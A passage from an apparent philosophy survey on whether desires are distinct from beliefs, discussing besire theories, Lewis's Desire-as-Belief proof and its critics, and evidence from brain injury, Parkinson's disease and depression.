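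It is less clear that her animals act without anything like a separate desire. Bees ignore a dance that directs them to a place where they have previously found a large body of water, so their response to the dance depends partly on what else they know. If chicks that had just eaten also ignored the hen, a Humean could say that hunger gives chicks a simple desire. The Humean theory is also about agents who act for reasons, and chicks probably don't act for reasons.

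Millikan's account of social norms is closer to the moral case. A child who hears "We don't eat peas with our fingers" learns at once how people behave and how to behave, and Millikan suggests that people usually grasp norms and social roles in the same way. The woman on the train might have thought that people get up for the elderly, without distinguishing what they do from what she should do. That thought is a better candidate for a besire than a considered moral judgement is, because Millikan allows that adults can separate the two aspects when they reflect. For example, a tourist can know that everyone in a city gives up seats for the elderly and feel no inclination to join in.

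### Gregory on desires as beliefs about reasons

Besire theorists usually add a special state to ordinary beliefs and desires. In *Might desires be beliefs about normative reasons for action?*, Gregory makes the more radical proposal that every desire to act is a belief that one has a normative reason to act. Someone who wants to read Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* believes that there is a reason to read it, perhaps that it will be fun. The reason need not be moral, and it may be weaker than the reasons against acting. Gregory can therefore agree with Humeans that every action involves a desire, while denying that desires are distinct from beliefs.

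One attraction of this view is that people often find out what they want by thinking about reasons. Someone whose friend offers him a spare plane ticket to China will decide whether he wants it by considering the sights, the food and the weather. Desires also seem to respond to testimony. Gregory says the trailer for *The King's Speech* made the film look extremely dull, but friends and reviewers had told him it was excellent, and he wanted to see it. The trailer for *Conan the Barbarian* looked thrilling, but he had heard the film was terrible and did not much want to go. He takes this to show that desires follow our beliefs about reasons rather than, as Scanlon thinks, what merely *seems* to us to be a reason.

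The table compares the views, using the woman on the train.

| View | What the state represents | What moves her | Can the belief occur without motivation? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humean theory | Her belief represents standing up as a way to make the man comfortable; her desire has his comfort as its goal | The desire and the belief together | Yes |
| Besire theory | That it is right to give up her seat | The same state, which is also a drive to give it up | No, unless only some moral beliefs are besires |
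| Every belief can motivate | Whatever the belief is about | The belief, which disposes her to act as if it were true | Only if something interferes |
| Desires are beliefs about reasons | That she has some reason to give up her seat | The belief, which is her desire to give it up | Yes, because desires do not always motivate |

Gregory defers David Lewis's formal objection to such theories and answers several others. To the objection that beliefs and desires have opposite directions of fit, he replies, like Price and Little, that the two directions apply to different contents. On his view, someone who wants to read *Foundation* represents it as true that they have a reason to read the book, and represents reading it as something to bring about.

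Hunger looks like a counterexample because people feel it whatever they believe. Gregory distinguishes the feeling in the stomach from the desire to eat. People often want dessert when they are not hungry, and someone on a religious fast may be hungry without wanting to eat. People normally believe that the feeling gives them a reason to eat, and on his view this belief is the desire. The distinction is sensible, but the fast is a doubtful example, since fasting is difficult partly because people still want food. Gregory would do better to say that they believe they have some reason to eat and a stronger reason not to.

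In cases of weakness of will, people seem to see a good reason to do something without wanting to do it. Gregory's example is Sally, who knows that she has excellent reasons to stop smoking but carries on. He replies that she does want to stop, which is why she finds her situation frustrating, but she isn't motivated enough to do it. Desires have the power to motivate but don't always do so, just as beer has the power to make people drunk but doesn't always do so.

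This is a plausible description of Sally, but it weakens the theory as a rival to the Humean one. If two smokers have the same belief about their reasons and only one is moved to stop, something else must explain the difference. Tiredness or habit could explain it, which would not help the Humean. But if the difference is that one smoker cares more about her health, a Humean will say that this caring is the desire. Gregory would have to show that the caring is just another belief about reasons, or a stronger one.

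Addiction raises the opposite problem. Amy, who has taken heroin for years, believes that she has very little reason to take it but craves it intensely. Gregory suggests that she may have a weak desire for heroin that motivates her far more than it should. Alternatively, she may be acting on a compulsion or primitive drive, which he doesn't count as a desire. He is most attracted to an explanation that combines these with an ordinary desire to avoid withdrawal.

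These answers leave Gregory with the same difficulty that Humeans have with unconscious desires. If someone is less motivated than her beliefs about reasons would suggest, he can say that her desire is failing to motivate her. If she is more motivated, he can say that the desire is motivating her too much or that a drive has taken over. A Humean can also fairly call Amy's drive a desire, since it leads her to do whatever she thinks will get her heroin. But the components of the mixture should behave differently. If a doctor convinced Amy that she could stop without withdrawal symptoms, she would lose one of her reasons for taking heroin, and any motivation that consisted in a belief about that reason should go too. If she still craved the drug just as much, that would be evidence that something other than that belief had been moving her.

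## Lewis's proof that desire is not belief about the good

If wanting something is a matter of believing it good, as theories like Gregory's suggest, the strength of a person's desire should presumably rise and fall with her confidence that the thing is good. The American philosopher David Lewis, in *Desire as Belief* (1988), put this idea as an equation and argued that no one who revises her beliefs rationally could keep satisfying it.

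Lewis starts with an example that seems to favour his opponents. A department has to choose between two candidates for a job. Neiss is your old friend, sensible and fair-minded. Meane is the opposite, but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane, against all your inclinations, because you believe that hiring Meane would be good. Lewis replies that you also had a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate. Only "warm" desires make us feel enthusiasm at the prospect of satisfying them. Cold desires are Hume's calm passions again, and they are just as hard to test for. Lewis hoped to give a stronger reply by using the equation to show that one anti-Humean explanation of your vote conflicts with the ordinary rules for revising beliefs.

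### Credence and desirability

Lewis works with the decision theory that Richard Jeffrey set out in *The Logic of Decision*. It represents a rational person's state of mind with two functions. C gives her credence in each proposition, and V gives its desirability, which we can think of as how much she would welcome the news that it is true. The choice of numbers is partly conventional.

The desirability of A is an average over the different ways in which A could be true, and each way counts in proportion to how likely it is if A is true. Where S₁, S₂ and so on are possibilities of which exactly one must hold:

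V(A) = V(A and S₁) × C(S₁ given A) + V(A and S₂) × C(S₂ given A) + …

Suppose a picnic in the sun is worth 10 to someone and a picnic in the rain is worth 2. If she thinks the chance of sun is 3/4 given that the picnic goes ahead, its desirability is 10 × 3/4 + 2 × 1/4 = 8. Her overall credence in sun might be much lower, because the organisers will cancel if the forecast is bad. This doesn't affect the picnic's desirability, which is an average over only the cases in which it goes ahead.

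The theory also needs a rule for learning, called conditionalising. When a person learns E and nothing else, her new credence in any proposition X should be her old credence in X given E. She rules out every possibility in which E is false and scales up her credences in the rest in proportion.

### The equation and what follows from it

The anti-Humean whom Lewis has in mind thinks that for each proposition A there is another proposition, "A is good", such that in every rational state of mind:

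V(A) = C(A is good)

Desirability here runs from 0 to 1 so that it can match a credence. Lewis leaves open what goodness consists in. The proof below comes from *Desire as belief II* (1996) and is simpler than his first.

1. Suppose that a rational person satisfies the equation and then learns that A is true.
2. V(A) stays the same, because it was already an average over cases in which A is true.
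3. Her credence that A is good becomes her old credence that A is good *given A*.
4. She is still rational, so she must still satisfy the equation.
5. Therefore C(A is good) must already have been equal to C(A is good given A).

Piller's *Doing What Is Best* restates the result as the claim that nothing can be evidence for its own goodness, which is hard to believe. In Piller's example, John will stay away from a party unless he is feeling cheerful, and his cheerfulness would make the party go well. His arrival is therefore evidence that it is good that he has arrived.

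Lewis's first proof had a similar result. Frederic discovers that Stanley, who escaped some pirates' anger by claiming to be an orphan, is not an orphan. Frederic now thinks it more likely both that the pirates will be angry with Stanley and that their anger would be good. But the equation implies that no single piece of evidence could change both his opinion about whether the pirates will be angry and his desire that they be angry.

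Even a person who at first doesn't treat A as evidence about whether A is good can't stay that way. This is a problem for anyone who accepts these consequences and says that rational people never treat A as such evidence.

### Hannah and the bypass

Hannah's local council has voted in private on whether to build a bypass. She has no idea how it voted or whether the bypass would be good, and she thinks the two questions are unrelated. A friend on the council, who knows both answers, will tell her only that the council has not rejected a bad bypass. In other words, either the bypass will be built or it would be good to build it.

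| Possibility | Credence before the remark | Credence after the remark |
|---|---|---|
| Built, and good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Built, and not good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not built, but would be good | 1/4 | 1/3 |
| Not built, and would not be good | 1/4 | 0 |

Let a good bypass be worth 1 and a bad one 0. Before the remark, Hannah's credence that the bypass would be good, given that it is built, is 1/2, so V(built) is 1/2. Her unconditional credence that it would be good is also 1/2, so she satisfies the equation. She would still satisfy it after learning that the bypass will be built.

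After the remark, her credence that the bypass would be good is 2/3, because it would be good in two of the three remaining cases. But she has learned nothing about whether the bypass is good *if it is built*. Good and bad are still equally likely in that case, so V(built) is still 1/2. Her desire no longer matches her belief, though she only conditionalised on what her friend said.

Williams (2010), in *Counterfactual desire as belief*, shows that the same thing happens whenever all four combinations initially have some credence. An anti-Humean who wants to keep the equation would have to say that rational people always rule out at least one combination.

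Williams thinks the weak point is the assumption that a rational person could learn any proposition by conditionalising on it. Perhaps we can't learn a fact such as A without changing some of our other views about what is good. Hannah's case makes this reply harder to accept, because a trustworthy friend seems able to tell her exactly what the proof requires. She also learns that her friend made the remark, but it is hard to see why that should make her desire match her belief again.

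### Confidence and degrees of goodness

Ruth Weintraub argued in 2007 that no sensible anti-Humean would accept Lewis's equation, and Daskal (2010), in *Absolute value as belief*, agrees that Lewis misstates the anti-Humean view and that this undermines his argument. The equation is false of ordinary people, who often fail to want what they think good. Bradley and Stefánsson (2015), in *Desire, Expectation and Invariance*, follow Weintraub in reading it as a claim about what rationality requires. But many Humeans can accept that claim. Smith, for example, thinks rationality links certain beliefs to matching desires but still counts them as separate states.

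Lewis's proof may also threaten some Humeans. Piller points out that a rational person will want to do what she concludes is best, even if she decides what is best entirely by consulting her own desires. This would be impossible if no belief could rationally require a desire, so he thinks the proof must contain a mistake. Piller's conclusion goes too far, because Lewis refutes only the claim that strength of desire matches degree of belief. A person can reliably want what she judges best without the strength of her desire matching her confidence in that judgement.

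The equation also does not distinguish how confident someone is that a thing is good from how good she thinks it is. Piller compares being certain that a phone works half the time with thinking there is a 50% chance that it works perfectly. If someone is certain that a biscuit would be slightly good, the equation requires her to want it as much as it is possible to want anything, but she should not want it that much.

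Bradley and Stefánsson give a more serious case. Two friends, Ann and Bob, fall overboard and may drown. You are 90 per cent sure that it would be good to save Ann, so by the equation the desirability of saving her is 0.9. Saving both seems about twice as desirable, meaning roughly that you would be indifferent between saving one for certain and a 50 per cent chance of saving both, with neither saved otherwise. The equation would then require a credence of about 1.8 that saving both is good, but credences can't be greater than 1. By the same reasoning, if six friends fell in, your credence that it would be good to save any particular one of them could be at most 1/6.

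This refutes the equation as it stands, but it doesn't dispose of the proof. Lewis considered a version with many degrees of goodness, in which V(A) equals the average degree of goodness the person expects A to have, and argued against it in much the same way. Hannah's bypass is a special case of this version with only two degrees, 0 and 1.

### Broome on expected goodness

Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, rejects Lewis's equation and proposes that a rational person desires something as much as she expects good from it. His thesis is about how good the whole world would be:

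V(A) = the sum, over every degree *i*, of *i* × C(the world is good to degree *i*, given A)

If Hannah cares only about the bypass, her expectation of good from its being built is 1/2 both before and after the remark. The remark changed her credence that the bypass would be good by changing the relative likelihood of cases in which it is not built. Those cases don't affect Broome's sum or the desirability of building the bypass.

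Broome gives up the assumption that there is some proposition in which Hannah's credence always equals the strength of her desire. As he says, "an expectation is not a belief". A gambler's expectation for a roll of a die is 3.5, but he doesn't believe the die will land on 3.5.

Broome thinks Humeans and anti-Humeans can both accept his thesis. They disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine how good a world is. An anti-Humean can still say that Hannah wants the bypass because of her beliefs, including those about what would be good, and that any desires involved result from those beliefs alone.

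This is a good way to rescue the general idea that beliefs about value determine desires, but it applies only to beliefs about complete outcomes. Williams notes that it is natural to want more, for example that believing it good to give this money to charity should itself motivate a person to give it. On Broome's view, a person's confidence that giving is good can change while her desire to give stays the same, as happened with Hannah.

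Huw Price had suggested a similar repair in 1989, replacing Lewis's equation with V(A) = C(A is good *given A*). He imagined being the sole heir of his Aunt Agatha, who is only periodically wealthy and intends to stay alive through any recession. Her death would therefore be evidence that the economy is doing well and that he will inherit a fortune. Price thinks he should consider this evidence when deciding how much to want her death, because we should assess an outcome on the supposition that it happens.

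Lewis replied that Price's equation is another way of writing V(A) = C(G given A), where G is the proposition that something objectively good happens. He called this "Desire by Necessity". He did not dispute that it was consistent, but said it was "not the right form of anti-Humeanism", because G is the same for everyone. Rational people with the same evidence and starting credences would then have the same desires. Some anti-Humeans might accept this result. Nagel, for example, thought that reason requires everyone to care about their own future and about other people.

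### Campbell's charge that the proof is unsound

Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that the proof begs the question. The proof assumes that "A is good" is logically independent of A, which he thinks can't be right if Lewis's equation is true. To show this, he assumes the equation for the sake of argument and introduces a proposition H, that a good state of affairs obtains. Trivially, it would be good for H to be true and it would not be good for H to be false. So by Lewis's equation, V(H) is 1 and V(not-H) is 0.

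Now take any proposition that is certain to be true, such as 1 = 1. Jeffrey's formula lets us work out its desirability by averaging over H and not-H, which gives C(H). We can also average over A and not-A, which gives V(A) × C(A) + V(not-A) × C(not-A). These must be equal. If the person then learns A, the second average reduces to V(A), and the first becomes C(H given A). So V(A) = C(H given A), and by Lewis's equation:

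C(A is good) = C(H given A)

Campbell concludes that, if the equation is true, a credence that A is good is really a conditional credence. Learning A can't change it, since it already supposes A, and Hannah's friend can't change it either. Hannah's credence that the bypass would be good should have stayed at 1/2, and the third possibility shouldn't have had its own row in the table.

I don't think the derivation shows that Lewis's argument is unsound. Hannah can wonder whether a bypass that the council rejected would have been good, and her friend can know the answer. If "the bypass would be good" is true in some of the possibilities she considers and false in others, the table is right and her credence that the bypass would be good does rise. Campbell has found another consequence of the equation that conflicts with this, and Lewis could take that conflict as another reason to reject the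 equation.

Lewis had also argued in 1976 that, except in trivial cases, a person's credence in one proposition given another cannot always equal her credence in any single proposition. He was writing about "if" sentences, but if he was right, no proposition could behave as Campbell needs "A is good" to behave. Campbell replies, fairly, that this would be a different argument from the one he is criticising and that the 1976 result is controversial. But anyone who uses Campbell's argument to save the equation has to say that thinking something good is not believing an ordinary proposition, and most anti-Humeans wanted to say that it is.

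### Letting "good" change its meaning

Lewis's anti-Humean needs a single proposition, "A is good", whose credence matches V(A) in every rational state of mind. Hájek and Pettit (2004), in *Desire Beyond Belief*, suggest that she could claim only that each state has some matching proposition, which may be a different one after she learns something. Lewis's proof doesn't work against this weaker thesis because it assumes that the proposition stays the same while the credences change.

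Lewis had anticipated this and thought it "too easy". We can nearly always find some proposition in which a person's credence happens to equal her desire for A, but nothing justifies calling that proposition "A is good". Such a proposition may not even exist. If Hannah distinguished only the possibilities in the table, every proposition she considers would have credence 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1 after the remark, and none would match her desire of 1/2.

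Hájek and Pettit therefore look for moral theories on which "good" or "right" naturally varies with a person's state of mind. The simplest is subjectivism, on which someone who calls a thing good is reporting that she approves of it. What she says depends on who she is and her attitudes at the time. The standard objection is that two people who argue about the bypass wouldn't really disagree, because each would only be reporting their own attitude. Hájek and Pettit reply that if the two people assume they have similar outlooks, a difference in attitude is a sign that at least one of them has made a mistake, which gives them something to discuss.

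Few opponents of Hume would want to escape Lewis's proof by accepting subjectivism. A more attractive option appeals to rightness. On many consequentialist theories, the right action is the one with the highest expected goodness given the agent's own credences. Goodness can still be objective, but when the agent's credences change, so does the standard that an action has to meet, and hence the content of her belief that it is right. Hájek and Pettit argue that non-consequentialists must give credences a similar role, since a person determined never to harm anyone still has to judge how likely each action is to cause harm.

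Piller makes the related proposal that degrees of goodness are themselves expectations, because a lottery ticket becomes more valuable, on any plausible view of value, once it is declared the winner. New evidence can change what a belief about a thing's degree of goodness is about, just as it can change what a belief about one's own credence is about. Someone may be certain that her credence in rain is 1/2, hear a forecast, and then be certain that it is 3/4. Conditionalising can't normally take a person from certainty in one thing to certainty in its opposite, but it can happen here because her second belief is about a different credence from her first.

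These proposals make Lewis's equation consistent by including part of the person's own state of mind in the content of her evaluative belief. Hájek and Pettit admit that this may be compatible with the spirit of Hume's view. They think Hume surely meant to separate desires from beliefs about a world that doesn't depend on desires, not from beliefs about how those desires are formed.

### Wanting what one already has

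The second step of the proof is that learning A leaves V(A) unchanged. Bradley and Stefánsson call this assumption Invariance and argue that Jeffrey's theory contradicts it. Jeffrey gave a fixed desirability, normally 0, to any proposition that is certain to be true, because it is not news. If you are almost sure that you will survive the day, hearing that you will is not very exciting. As you become certain of something good, its desirability falls towards 0. Socrates similarly says in Plato's *Symposium* that people desire only what they don't yet have.

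Stefánsson, in *Desires, beliefs and conditional desirability*, notes that several philosophers, including Jeffrey, have assumed that learning something can't change the value of a completely specific possibility. Lewis also argued for this assumption, on the grounds that a completely specific possibility includes the facts about what is good. If we ask how good it would be for everyone to be in agony in a world where pain is the only good, we should answer that it would be very good, whatever we actually believe about pain. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that such possibilities would have to include claims about their own goodness, and that anti-Humeans need not believe in propositions that refer to themselves in this way.

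The disagreement is partly about how to measure desirability. We can keep the value of each complete possibility fixed, as Williams does, instead of resetting the scale whenever someone learns something. Learning A then leaves V(A) unchanged, and Hannah's numbers still hold. Bradley and Stefánsson agree that learning need not change which worlds are better than which, but say that only the numbers change.

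But an anti-Humean who uses the moving scale must let her beliefs about goodness change with it. When you learn that Ann is safe, the news value of her safety drops to that of a certainty. Lewis's equation would then require you to become less confident that her safety is good, and the version with many degrees would require you to think it less good. Either change is much stranger than no longer finding the news exciting. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that this is a feature of the scale, and that "good to degree *i*" should pick out different worlds as the person learns more. They amend Broome's thesis in the same way, since his sum doesn't change when a person learns A. Their solution depends on the kind of shifting content that Hájek and Pettit proposed, even though they reject the proof for a different reason.

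### Causal decision theory

Hearing that you will see a doctor this week is bad news, because most people who see doctors are ill. But seeing a doctor does not make you ill, and may well help. Jeffrey's theory measures an action's value as news, while causal decision theory measures the value of what the action would bring about. In *Supposition and Choice*, Collins describes this as a difference between two ways of revising beliefs on the supposition that A. Jeffrey's followers conditionalise on A, while causal theorists ask how things would be if A were made true.

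Lewis was a causal decision theorist about which actions to choose, but he kept Jeffrey's measure of how desirable things are. Byrne and Hájek's *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory* (1997) suggests that the anti-Humean should use the causal measure for desire as well. As Williams says, it does seem odd that someone could want something all things considered, be able to bring it about, and yet be rational in preventing it.

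This change blocks the second step of the proof, because the causal value of A, unlike its value in Jeffrey's sense, can change when you learn A. For example, if you learn that you will see a doctor, you become more confident that you are ill, which changes your estimate of how much good the visit would do.

Williams argues that the proof can be rebuilt in causal decision theory. In one standard form of the theory, a person works out the value of her action under each hypothesis about what depends causally on what. If she is certain which hypothesis is true, the causal value of A equals its value in Jeffrey's sense. The original proof then works for her, and one such person is enough to refute an equation that is supposed to hold for every rational person. In another standard form, values depend on objective chances. Williams repeats the proof for someone who knows these chances, using them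 in place of credences.

Lewis finds one form of the theory in which the equation still holds. It uses imaging, which supposes A by moving the credence of each possibility to the possibility that would have obtained if A had been true. "A is good" then means that if A were true, a good outcome would result. Supposing A doesn't change a person's credence in this conditional, so Lewis's independence condition always holds.

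But Williams thinks imaging leads to terrible decisions. Suppose the devil offers you two sweets if you play a game and one if you refuse. In the game, he flips a fair coin a great many times, and you go to hell if it lands heads every time. On some theories of counterfactuals, including Lewis's, it is true that the coin *wouldn't* land heads every time. Imaging then gives hell no weight, which implies that you should play for the extra sweet. A defender of imaging could adopt a different theory of counterfactuals, but Williams expects similar cases to arise wherever imaging departs from the known chances. The drowning friends are a problem for the simple equation on every causal version, since saving both would do about twice as much good as saving one.

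### How much anti-Humeanism is left

Byrne and Hájek also suggest that the proof may apply only to "hyper-idealised" agents. Real people don't have exact credences, so perhaps an anti-Humean needs only a rough match between desire and belief. But the mismatch can be large. If Hannah had started out 99 per cent sure that the council would reject the bypass and, independently, 99 per cent sure that the bypass would be bad, her friend's remark would have raised her credence that it would be good from 1/100 to just over 1/2, while V(built) would have stayed at 1/100. So even if real people may not need to be perfectly consistent, the approximate version of the equation fails too.

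Broome's thesis avoids this problem but faces another. Nissan-Rozen (2015), in *A triviality result for the "Desire by Necessity" thesis*, proves that the thesis and three other reasonable conditions can hold together only in trivial cases. But Bradley and Stefánsson show that the thesis follows from Jeffrey's formula once we allow propositions about how good the world is, so it can't be inconsistent with Jeffrey's theory alone. The conflict must involve the added conditions. Nissan-Rozen's result therefore doesn't refute the thesis, but an anti-Humean who wants to keep the thesis has to give up at least one of those conditions.

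I think Lewis refuted the claim that, for some fixed proposition about A's goodness, a rational person's credence in it always equals the strength of her desire for A. This matters most to people who identify desires with beliefs. If Gregory is right that wanting to read a book is believing that there is a reason to read it, he can't also say that the strength of the desire is the person's confidence in that belief. He could instead say that the strength depends on how strong she expects the reasons to be if she reads the book, which would be close to Broome's thesis.

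Lewis's proof is much less of a threat to anti-Humeans who think that beliefs *produce* desires. May's account of Roberta doesn't require that her new desire to help be exactly as strong as the belief that produced it, or that it change by the same amount whenever she learns something new. Nagel's example of the hungry shopper doesn't require desire and belief to match in this way either.

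## Evidence from brain injury, depression and Parkinson's disease

Lewis's proof is about perfectly rational people, but some real people who fall ill or injure their brains seem to lose the motivation that used to go with their beliefs. Suppose this happens to the woman on the train. She still says people ought to give up their seats for the frail, and can explain why, but she now stays seated.

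Only some theories rule this out. If a moral belief is always also a drive to act, as the strong form of besire theory holds, she can't have kept the belief, and careful questioning should reveal that it has changed. A Humean who accepts separability expects cases like hers, because an injury could remove her desire to help and leave her beliefs intact. But most anti-Humeans can accept such cases too. May can say that she has lost the disposition to form desires that match her moral beliefs, Bromwich that something is interfering with her belief, and Gregory that desires do not always motivate. Smith can say that his internalism no longer applies to her, because she has stopped being practically rational. Cases like hers directly test only the strongest claims, but they bear on the other views indirectly if they help show how beliefs normally lead to action.

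### The route from thought to movement

In a chapter of Lauria and Deonna's *The Nature of Desire* (2017), Timothy Schroeder (not the Schroeder who defined the Humean theory of reasons) uses the anatomy of the brain to argue against cognitivism, the view that beliefs or similar states are the only basic source of motivation. His main example of a cognitivist is Scanlon, who thinks that judgements about reasons move us. Schroeder traces the causes of bodily movement back through the brain and asks where such a judgement could be.

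The motor cortex is the last part of the brain to act before a movement, and controls simple movements such as making a fist. Other areas organise these into more complex ones, such as grasping an object. Perceptions and thoughts constantly stimulate these other areas, and often prime several incompatible movements at once. Seeing a friend might prime both a hug and a handshake. The basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, suppress all such movements by default and release only some.

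Two inputs determine which movements they release. One comes from perception and thought. The other is dopamine, a chemical signal from a small area called the substantia nigra, which is part of the brain's reward system. The orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, registers some perceptions and thoughts as rewards but not others. The dopamine signal then rises if there is more reward than expected and falls if there is less. In Schroeder's example, seeing a new book in your office primes you to reach for it and to say "book". If new books are rewarding for you, the dopamine signal helps release the reaching movement.

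Schroeder finds two routes by which a thought might cause action without help from the reward system. It could act directly on the areas that organise movement, but it would have to overcome suppression by the basal ganglia. This seems to happen in Tourette syndrome, where people experience the resulting tics as involuntary. Alternatively, a thought could act through the basal ganglia while the current reward signal made little difference. Schroeder identifies this as the route of habit, because earlier dopamine signals have shaped how the basal ganglia respond. In one experiment, people learned by trial and error whether arbitrary pictures predicted "rain" or "shine". People with amnesia improved almost as fast as healthy people, though they remembered nothing of the training. People with Parkinson's disease remembered it normally but kept guessing almost at random. Ordinary intentional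 actions are neither tics nor habits, so Schroeder concludes that neither route explains them.

A cognitivist could reply that judgements about reasons are located in the reward system itself. But that system lacks the connections to memory and consciousness that would let us notice or remember particular judgements, so none of the judgements about reasons that we are aware of making would be real ones. Activity in the reward system also normally causes pleasure, whereas judging that one has a reason to do something normally doesn't. More modestly, a cognitivist could say that a thought about reasons is a sincere judgement only if it is connected to the reward system. But tastes and colours are connected to that system too. Someone may reach for another slice of mango because of how it tastes, without judging anything about reasons. The cognitivist would have to say either that the taste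 could not have moved her by itself or that reaching for the mango was not really an action. Schroeder admits that the anatomy does not strictly refute either answer.

This is a good argument against the claim that judgements about reasons are the *only* source of motivation. It is much weaker against Nagel and May, who need only claim that a belief can produce a new desire. Schroeder suggests that an intrinsic desire is a representation with the right connection to the reward system, and he allows that what the orbitofrontal cortex processes as a reward can change. If Roberta's new belief that she ought to help the textile workers caused such a change, it would give her a new intrinsic desire by a route that the anatomy permits. May treats whether beliefs do this as a causal question, and a map of the brain's connections cannot answer it alone.

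### Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's disease kills the cells of the substantia nigra that supply the basal ganglia with dopamine. Patients find it increasingly hard to start an action or switch to a new one, and a total loss of this dopamine would paralyse them. Yet they still say they have reason to do the same things as before. Schroeder thinks this is a serious problem for a cognitivist who locates judgements about reasons in the reward system, because that view implies that a paralysed patient can no longer judge that she has reason to get up.

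But the patient presumably still wants to get up, too. A Humean who identified her desire with the dopamine signal would have to deny this, which is just as odd. If the Humean says that her desire has survived but can no longer produce movement, an anti-Humean can say the same about her belief. The paralysis shows that people need dopamine to act, whatever kind of state their motivation comes from.

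Patients who can act but don't bother to are more relevant. In *Understanding disrupted motivation in Parkinson's disease through a value-based decision-making lens*, Le Heron, Morris and Manohar (2025) estimate that 30–40 per cent of people with the disease have apathy, a pathological loss of motivation that can begin before any trouble with movement. In the experiments they review, patients decide whether to make an effort for a reward. Apathetic patients turn down small rewards more often than other patients, but are just as likely to accept when the reward is large enough, even if it takes more effort.

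Two relatively large studies tested patients both on and off medication that restores dopamine. The medication made patients more willing to work hard for medium or large rewards, whether or not they were apathetic. If apathy were simply a shortage of dopamine, the medication should have made apathetic patients choose like the others. Le Heron and colleagues add that doctors usually set the dose to treat movement problems, so it may not fully restore the pathways most important for motivation. Even so, the results make it risky to equate losing dopamine with losing desire. They also show that apathetic patients' motivation is weaker, not absent, since they still act when the offer is good enough.

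### Patients with prefrontal damage

The philosopher Adina Roskies argues in *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational* (2003) that some patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (the lower middle part of the front of the brain) make normal moral judgements but are not inclined to act on them. She therefore calls them "walking counterexamples" to internalism. The best-known patient is EVR. Jasser's *Motivational Internalism and Normativity* (2017) describes how he could still reason well after his injury but could not keep a job. He needed two hours to get ready for work, and sometimes spent a whole day shaving and washing his hair.

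The physiological evidence comes largely from skin conductance, which rises when emotional arousal makes someone sweat slightly. In *Individuals with sociopathic behavior caused by frontal damage fail to respond autonomically*, Damasio, Tranel and Damasio (1990) found that such patients responded abnormally to socially meaningful stimuli but normally to a loud noise. Damasio and colleagues proposed that when healthy people consider options similar to past ones, they partly relive the bodily feelings that went with the earlier rewards and punishments, and that these patients do not.

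Researchers have also tested this with a card game. Players choose from four decks, two of which offer large wins but even larger losses. Healthy players try these decks, lose money and move to the safer ones, while patients keep preferring the bad decks. *Failure to Respond Autonomically to Anticipated Future Outcomes* (1996) measured skin conductance in seven patients and twelve comparison participants, and found that the patients lacked the normal response to outcomes that had not happened yet.

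The philosopher Michael Cholbi doubts that patients with ventromedial frontal damage have the moral beliefs they express. He suggests that they may only reason hypothetically, for example that if enslaving people is wrong, then so is selling them. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, replies that hypothetical reasoning alone would not enable them to answer "Is it wrong to sell human beings?", which they answer as other people do. Cholbi also argues that they are bad at working out what other people believe, and so may be wrong about their own beliefs. But the test they fail is one of recognising social blunders, which requires understanding how someone feels. They pass the standard tests of understanding that others can have false beliefs.

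Roskies thinks that people need this part of the brain to acquire moral concepts but not to keep them. She compares the patients to people with damage to the hippocampus, who can't form new memories of events but still remember their earlier lives. Her account predicts that damage in infancy will have worse effects, and it seems to. *Impairment of social and moral behavior related to early damage*, by Anderson, Bechara and colleagues, describes two adults who were injured before they were 16 months old. Roskies cites them as people whose injuries prevented them from learning moral concepts.

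Patients injured as adults may not have entirely normal moral judgement. Greene and Haidt (2002) describe their abstract social knowledge as preserved, but acting well also requires noticing what is going on. *Deficits in Social Knowledge Following Damage to Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* compared 20 patients with damage in this area, nine with damage elsewhere in the prefrontal cortex and 23 healthy volunteers. Only the first group had trouble interpreting nonverbal expressions of emotion. Someone with this difficulty might sincerely believe that it is wrong to upset people but fail to see when he is upsetting them. *Prefrontal Damage Impairs Judgment of Intent* (2010) found that moral judgement itself was impaired when patients judged cases such as attempted murder.

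An internalist can also argue that the patients have some moral motivation. A patient with a weak skin response might still be slightly motivated to keep a promise but much more strongly drawn to an immediate reward. Such a patient would be a counterexample only to the strong form of internalism. To refute the weak form, Roskies needs patients with no moral motivation at all, and neither the card game nor the patients' everyday behaviour shows that they have none.

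Jasser points out that the patients neglect their own interests as much as other people's, and says that no account she has seen records them making judgements about what they *ought* to do. Their imprudence also makes them awkward evidence for the Humean theory. EVR presumably wanted to keep his job and knew that he had to arrive on time to do so, but he still didn't act on this desire and belief. If his case shows that moral beliefs don't motivate, it seems also to show that desires combined with beliefs don't. A Humean will probably say that EVR's desire was too weak, or that something prevented it from working, but an internalist can say the same about his moral beliefs.

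Roskies concludes that moral beliefs cause motivation in healthy people because of how their brains are wired, and that injury can break the connection. This contradicts the claim that moral belief *necessarily* motivates, but it is compatible with May's view that Roberta's belief produced her desire to help.

### Depression, apathy and effort

The American philosopher Michael Stocker described less dramatic losses of motivation in "Desiring the Bad" (1979). Tiredness, despair or a feeling of futility can leave people unmoved by things they still believe to be good. One of his examples is a politician who used to care deeply about suffering in other countries and worked to relieve it. He knows how much good he could still do, but is no longer willing to try, except for his family and close friends.

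Stocker's examples are convincing as descriptions of human life, but they don't show what such people have lost. The politician may care less about the result, or he may care as much as before but the work now seems harder to him. Experiments can partly separate these explanations by varying reward and effort independently. In *Fronto-motor circuits linked to effort-based decision-making and apathy in healthy subjects*, for example, volunteers considered 16 offers, each combining one of four payments (1 to 20 euro cents) with one of four levels of effort (20 to 80 per cent of the strongest contraction they could make with their right biceps). They accepted fewer offers as the effort increased and more as the payment increased.

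*A computational approach to understanding effort-based decision-making in depression* used a similar task, in which people squeezed a handgrip to gather apples. It compared 41 unmedicated people with depression, 46 unmedicated people who had recovered from it, and 93 healthy volunteers, 36 of whom had a family history of depression. The depressed and recovered groups were both less willing than the healthy volunteers to make the effort, so the reluctance seems to outlast the illness. The difference came mainly from a general tendency to turn offers down, not from caring less about the reward's size or more about the effort required.

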